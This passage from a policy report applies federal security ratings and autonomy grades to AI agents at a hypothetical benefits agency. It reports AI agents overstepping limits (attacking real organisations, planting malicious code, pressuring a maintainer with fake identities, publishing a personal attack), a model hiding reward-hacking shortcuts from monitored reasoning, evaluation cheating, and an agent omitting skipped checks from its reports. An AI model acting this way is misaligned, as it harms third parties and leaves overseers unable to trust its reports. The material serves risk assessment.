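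AISI had its own incident in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

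Anthropic and AISI did not rate these environments under FIPS 199, but the incidents make a good test of the method. A rater who considered only what was meant to be in the environment, such as practice machines and invented secrets, would choose (low, low, low). A rater who considered reach would get a different result:

| Test environment | What the agent can reach | Reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|
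| Disconnected from outside networks, and testers have checked this | The test machines | (low, low, low), on condition that the environment stays disconnected |
| Connected by mistake | Outside systems that the agent can break into, and anyone who installs its software | (moderate, high, moderate), although the record would probably show (low, low, low) |
| Connected on purpose | The same | (moderate, high, moderate) |

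The usual reason for leaving out break-ins doesn't apply here, because the testers could expect the agent to attempt them. They asked it to break into systems and switched off the safeguards that might have stopped it. Confidentiality and availability are both at least moderate, because the agent may download strangers' personal data and delete live records. Integrity is high because anyone can install a package from a public repository, and a malicious package can use whatever access the installing system gives it. A stricter rater could choose high for all three, because an agent with an open connection could reach systems where a leak or an outage would do more than serious harm.

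A narrow reading of FIPS 199 could still produce a lower rating. The standard covers harm to individuals and to the organisation's operations and assets, but it doesn't list harm to other companies. A rater might count the harm to people whose data the agent took and the testing organisation's legal costs, but leave out the damage to the company that owned the database. That would defeat the purpose of rating such a test, since nearly all the serious harm happens outside the testing organisation. NIST's instruction to consider the national interest gives the rater a reason to include the damage to that company.

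This is easier to see after the incidents. AISI had judged internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A low rating might have been defensible for a model with very little ability to carry out attacks, but it was no longer defensible by July 2026, because Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack three months earlier.

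As with read-only access, the rater can count a block if the network enforces it and somebody has tested it, but can't count an instruction to the model. Anthropic's models had no such block, only a statement in their instructions that the internet was unavailable. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026), in its follow-up to the July incident, also concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

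### Deception, gamed tests and hidden shortcuts

Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe what can happen to information. Some misaligned conduct is harmful even though it is hard to say what information anyone disclosed, altered or blocked:

| Conduct | Nearest objective | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gives false labels to records it sorts | Integrity | Well, because other people act on the labels |
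| An agent coaches an employee to disclose confidential information | Confidentiality | Well, if the rater counts people among the routes for a leak |
| An agent publishes a personal attack on someone | Integrity | Poorly, because the message is unauthorised but may contain only accurate, public facts |
| An agent takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | Integrity | Partly, because this covers the faulty work but not the silence |
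| A model cheats in a test before an agency deploys it | None | The agency has no deployment to rate yet |

Lynch and colleagues observed false labelling and the coaching of employees in their simulations. They also describe a real case in which the maintainer of a software library rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A rater can count the harm to him under integrity if the list of information types includes the agent's published messages, but "modification" describes that harm poorly.

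Hidden shortcuts are harder to place in the ratings. During training, a model can sometimes score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

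Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts increased by 26%. At the start of training, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end it took 36.4% that way. If the features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled:

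1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But the run was small and contributed to no production model, and the percentages are of shortcuts, not of all the model's work. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

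For the benefits agency, an agent's silence about a shortcut matters mainly because it delays discovery. Suppose the coding agent repairs a rounding rule without comparing the new payments with the correct amounts, and the patch overpays every claimant by 0.1%. If the agent reports that it made the comparison, the rater can count the false report under integrity because staff act on it. If the report doesn't mention the comparison, every sentence in it may be true. The rater can still count the faulty patch, but not the omission, because the omission altered no record.

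The error costs $40,000 a day. If staff found it when they closed the monthly accounts, the agency would have lost $1.2 million, which is a moderate impact. If they skipped their own check because they assumed the agent had checked the totals, the loss would pass $5 million after 125 days and the impact would become high. A rater who considers how long an error could go unnoticed can therefore include the effect of a hidden shortcut, even though shortcuts are not named in any of the three objectives.

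AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets a misleadingly good score by cheating in a coding test, the benefits agency might choose it for work that it can't do reliably. The resulting errors would count under integrity, but the cheating wouldn't be rated because it happened before the agency had a deployment to rate.

Federal security ratings have never fully assessed a system's quality or fairness. Agencies can review those separately, and most of the serious harm in these cases eventually appears as a wrong payment, a leak or a false record. This answers much of the objection that the ratings miss misaligned behaviour. But two agents with the same security category could still differ greatly in how honestly they report their work, and a programmer who relies on those reports would want to know that.

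### Copies of one model in many agencies

An agency can add up the losses from its own agents when they might fail together. The federal method has no step for adding up losses across agencies that use the same model, because each agency rates its own systems. The benefits agency doesn't know how many other agencies use the model behind its coding agent or what they have connected it to.

Copies of a model often share a tendency to misbehave. In Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7, four separate runs of one test attacked the same outside company. In AISI's exercise, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts.

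But copies of a model don't always do the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs in the simulated research job, but disclosed this in eight of them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

It is therefore more accurate to treat a shared tendency as a probability. If each copy has a probability *p* of misbehaving in a certain situation, and *n* copies meet that situation independently, then:

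probability that at least one misbehaves = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and 300 deployments, the chance of at least one failure somewhere in the government is about 95%. Yet each agency would probably see its own agent behave properly and have little reason to investigate. The copies may also fail on the same day, for instance if a change in the law gives all of them a similar task.

Agencies have used the same operating systems, with the same flaws, for decades. They rate each system separately and rely on warnings and repairs when someone finds a flaw. But a software flaw usually does harm only after an attacker exploits it, whereas a misaligned model can do harm whenever a situation triggers the behaviour. The benefits agency also can't repair a model that an outside company trained. It can only change the agent's instructions or access, switch to another model or wait for a new version.

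The rule for shared infrastructure covers part of the problem. If one federal service hosted the model for every agency, the coding agent alone would make that service's integrity level high. The rule wouldn't apply if each agency ran a copy on its own servers, because there would be no common service to rate. A service hosting the model for 300 agencies could also have the same rating as one hosting it for a single payments agency, because high is the top of the scale.

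## Grades to record beside the three ratings

FIPS 199 lets an agency record some of what the three ratings leave out. NIST requires agencies to use the standard's categories whenever a federal rule requires a security categorization, but also lets them use "additional security designators" at their discretion. The standard doesn't prescribe what a designator should measure, so the benefits agency could put a grade for human oversight next to (moderate, high, moderate) without waiting for new rules. Such a grade could justify extra controls, but it could not replace any of the three levels or excuse the agency from the high baseline.

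### How much the agent does without a person

A programmer's approval of patches doesn't change the coding agent's integrity level, but an autonomy grade gives the agency a place to record it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when a specified risky step needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only monitor the agent.

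Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools could stop for feedback at every step. An autonomy grade therefore adds information to the impact levels, which depend on the agent's reach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents into risk tiers, adopts all five levels of their autonomy scale.

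On this scale the constructed coding agent is at level 4, because it works alone but needs a programmer's approval to merge a patch. That single number hides the payment holds, which the agent places without asking anyone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a scale that works better for individual actions:

| Grade | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
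| A0 | Observe only |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose actions |
| A2 | Take a consequential action only after approval |
| A3 | Take consequential actions by itself within set limits |
| A4 | Also delegate some of its authority to other agents |

The coding agent is A2 for patches and A3 for holds. A reviewer can check the difference by attempting each action without approval.

The agency has to name the scale it uses, because the same level number, and even the same role name, can mean different things on different scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes the user's role, with the user as collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one that describes the AI's role instead, with the AI as consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3. Another scale in the compendium measures the range of tasks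 a system can do, from a single task to all of them.

Both scales applied to the coding agent also have a loophole. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, and A2 accepts an "equivalent external confirmation" in place of human approval. An agent supervised only by a second agent could therefore get a reassuring grade. The benefits agency should require that the approver be a person and record who that person is.

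A named approver may still have no time to read what they approve. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. The agency can test its reviewers by adding known faults to a few patches in a test copy and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the patches are nominally A2 but don't meet that grade in practice.

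### OWASP's score for agent vulnerabilities

OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes software security guidance, has a system called AIVSS for scoring flaws in AI agents. AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to the agent's features. The current version, v0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

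The assessor scores ten features at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, powerful tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and the ability to alter its own code or instructions. If *B* is the CVSS score, *F* the sum of the ten features, *T* a multiplier for how far attackers have got with the flaw, and *M* a multiplier for safeguards, then:

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

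AIVSS score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the features add up to 6.5:

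uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 ≈ 7.1

The flaw moves from the Low band to the High band. In such cases, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because repairing the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. Strong safeguards would lower the score to 4.7, which is Medium.

The formula gives flaws in the most autonomous agents nearly the same score. If all ten features score 1 and *T* is 0.97, the score before safeguards is 9.7 + 0.03*B*, so every flaw lands between 9.7 and 10. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores are all High or Critical.

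AIVSS would not fill the main gap in the federal ratings either. It scores vulnerabilities, and an agent that conceals a shortcut may have none that CVSS can describe. Its safeguards multiplier also conflicts with the federal rule that protection doesn't lower an impact level. The benefits agency can use AIVSS to decide which flaws to deal with first, but should keep the result out of the security category. The agency should be especially careful with OWASP's suggestion that a committee classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, because staff could confuse these classes with the federal levels.

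### The test for high-impact AI

Besides the three ratings, civilian agencies already have to judge whether an agent's use is "high-impact". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the memorandum created this single category for AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety.

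Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, quotes the test. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
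- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, wrote this advice in August 2026 and treats M-25-21 as the controlling rule. Some uses, such as screening job applicants, are presumed to be high-impact unless an official documents why they don't meet the definition.

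The high-impact grade is yes or no. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for high-impact AI, and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risk properly. Agencies may waive individual practices. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), they must also report each high-impact use individually.

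This test covers harm that the security ratings exclude by design. If the benefits agency ordered its agent to place holds under an unfair rule, integrity would be intact, but the holds could still be high-impact because claimants would lose access to their money.

Kupor asks what actually justifies a decision, not just whether a human approved it. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, but it is one if officials simply ratify the output, regardless of the written procedure. Kupor's examples all concern hiring, but the reasoning also applies to the coding agent. Its holds are high-impact because they take effect before anyone has examined the claim. Its patches need not be high-impact, provided a programmer checks each one against the payment rules and records the reasons for accepting it.

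OMB applies the memorandum to functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them, so the unit being judged also differs from that of a security category. One deployment can therefore contain both a high-impact use and an ordinary one, which the agency should record separately. The memorandum doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system.

### What the multinational guidance asks for

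Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and increasing autonomy in stages as evidence accumulates. Operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The document contains no scale for grading deployments.

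The guidance advises organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, which also supports keeping new grades inside the existing process.

The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The benefits agency's deployment, which is rated (moderate, high, moderate) and has a token for the production database, is hard to reconcile with that. The guidance isn't binding on the agency, but the official who accepts the risk should record why the agency is departing from it.

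### A fourth objective or separate grades

An agency could instead add a fourth rated objective, such as safety, with the same three levels. Raters would then have to consider harmful conduct that the other objectives don't cover well, such as an agent publishing an attack on a person. They already know the scale, so they would need little extra training.

A fourth level for safety would often repeat the integrity level, because the existing levels already count deaths, injuries and financial losses. The federal control tables have no column for safety, so the new level would not lead to any particular controls. If it counted towards the high-water mark, it would also make the overall level less informative, because 65 of the 81 possible categories would be high (80%), compared with 19 of 27 now (70%). Most importantly, a safety level would not distinguish two deployments with the same access,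 even if the model in one of them misbehaved far more often.

Separate grades for oversight and likelihood can distinguish those two deployments without changing their impact levels. The agency can update the grades when it changes the model or the approval rules. An official might treat a good grade as a reason to weaken the baseline, but the federal rules don't allow that.

Oversight is easier to grade than likelihood, because a reviewer can test whether an action needs approval. A likelihood grade would suggest more knowledge than agencies have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and vary by scenario, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The MATRA method's likelihood scores rest on expert judgement, so they don't solve this problem. An agency does better to record the evidence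 itself, with the model version, date and test conditions, and weigh it later in the risk assessment. A line recording harm outside the three objectives would cover most of what a safety rating could add.

### Whether two raters would agree

Every extra grade takes time and gives raters another chance to disagree. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* asserts that assessors may interpret the same evidence differently, but does not measure how often. It proposes fixed rules that always turn the same scores into the same result. A person still scores each safeguard from 0 to 3, so two people could disagree at that step. Even on the federal three-level scale, Veterans Affairs staff disagreed about the patient-advocate system.

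Small disagreements can matter more in a formula. Suppose two raters at the constructed agency use AIVSS to score a demonstrated flaw in the coding agent, with a CVSS score of 6.0 and no safeguards. They differ by half a point on three features, such as whether the agent's logs are "partial" or too poor to trace its decisions. One reaches a feature total of 6.5 and the other 8.0:

6 + 4 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 8.5 (High)

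6 + 4 × 0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 9.1 (Critical)

OWASP warns against giving much weight to a score's decimals. It advises users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent and never to average them, but this doesn't help when raters' scores fall on opposite sides of a band boundary.

An agency can measure agreement on its own grades by having two people rate the same agents separately. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose each rater calls 40 of 50 agents high-impact, and they give the same answer for 40 of the 50. That is 80% agreement, but two people who each said yes 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% of agents (0.8² + 0.2²). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

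kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agree perfectly. These raters need clearer instructions before anyone relies on their answers.

### The coding agent's completed record

The constructed agency tests its agent by replaying 300 old tickets in a copy of its systems. It then enters the results next to the security category:

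| Entry | What the constructed agency records |
|---|---|
| Security category | (moderate, high, moderate); overall impact level high |
| Main conditions | The database accepts the token only from the deployment's servers; the agent has no credential for the offline copy; addresses of people in hiding stay in a separate system |
| Autonomy, on the A0–A4 scale | Holds: A3. Direct changes to live records: A3, if the token permits them. Patches: A2, with a named programmer as approver |
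| High-impact AI | Holds: yes. Patches: no, while a programmer checks each one against the payment rules |
| Evidence on conduct | Model version and test date; no unauthorised holds in 300 replayed tickets; in 12 of them, the agent's report left out that it had skipped a required check |
| Limits of that evidence | Old tickets only; the agent may have recognised the test |
| Harm outside the three objectives | None found; review if the agent gets a tool for contacting the public |

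The 300 runs produced no unauthorised holds, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, by the same method that allows a rate of up to 16% after 20 clean runs. If the agent handles 150 tickets a day, that could mean about two unauthorised holds a day.

The 12 incomplete reports are more useful to the programmers, who now know that they can't rely on the agent's account of its own checks. They decide to compare payments with the correct amounts themselves before approving a patch.

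The agency could also change the payments system so that it rejects any hold without a programmer's approval. Holds would move from A3 to A2, and they might no longer be high-impact if the programmer examined each claim independently. The integrity level would stay high. Direct changes to live records would stay at A3 until the agency replaced the token with a read-only one.
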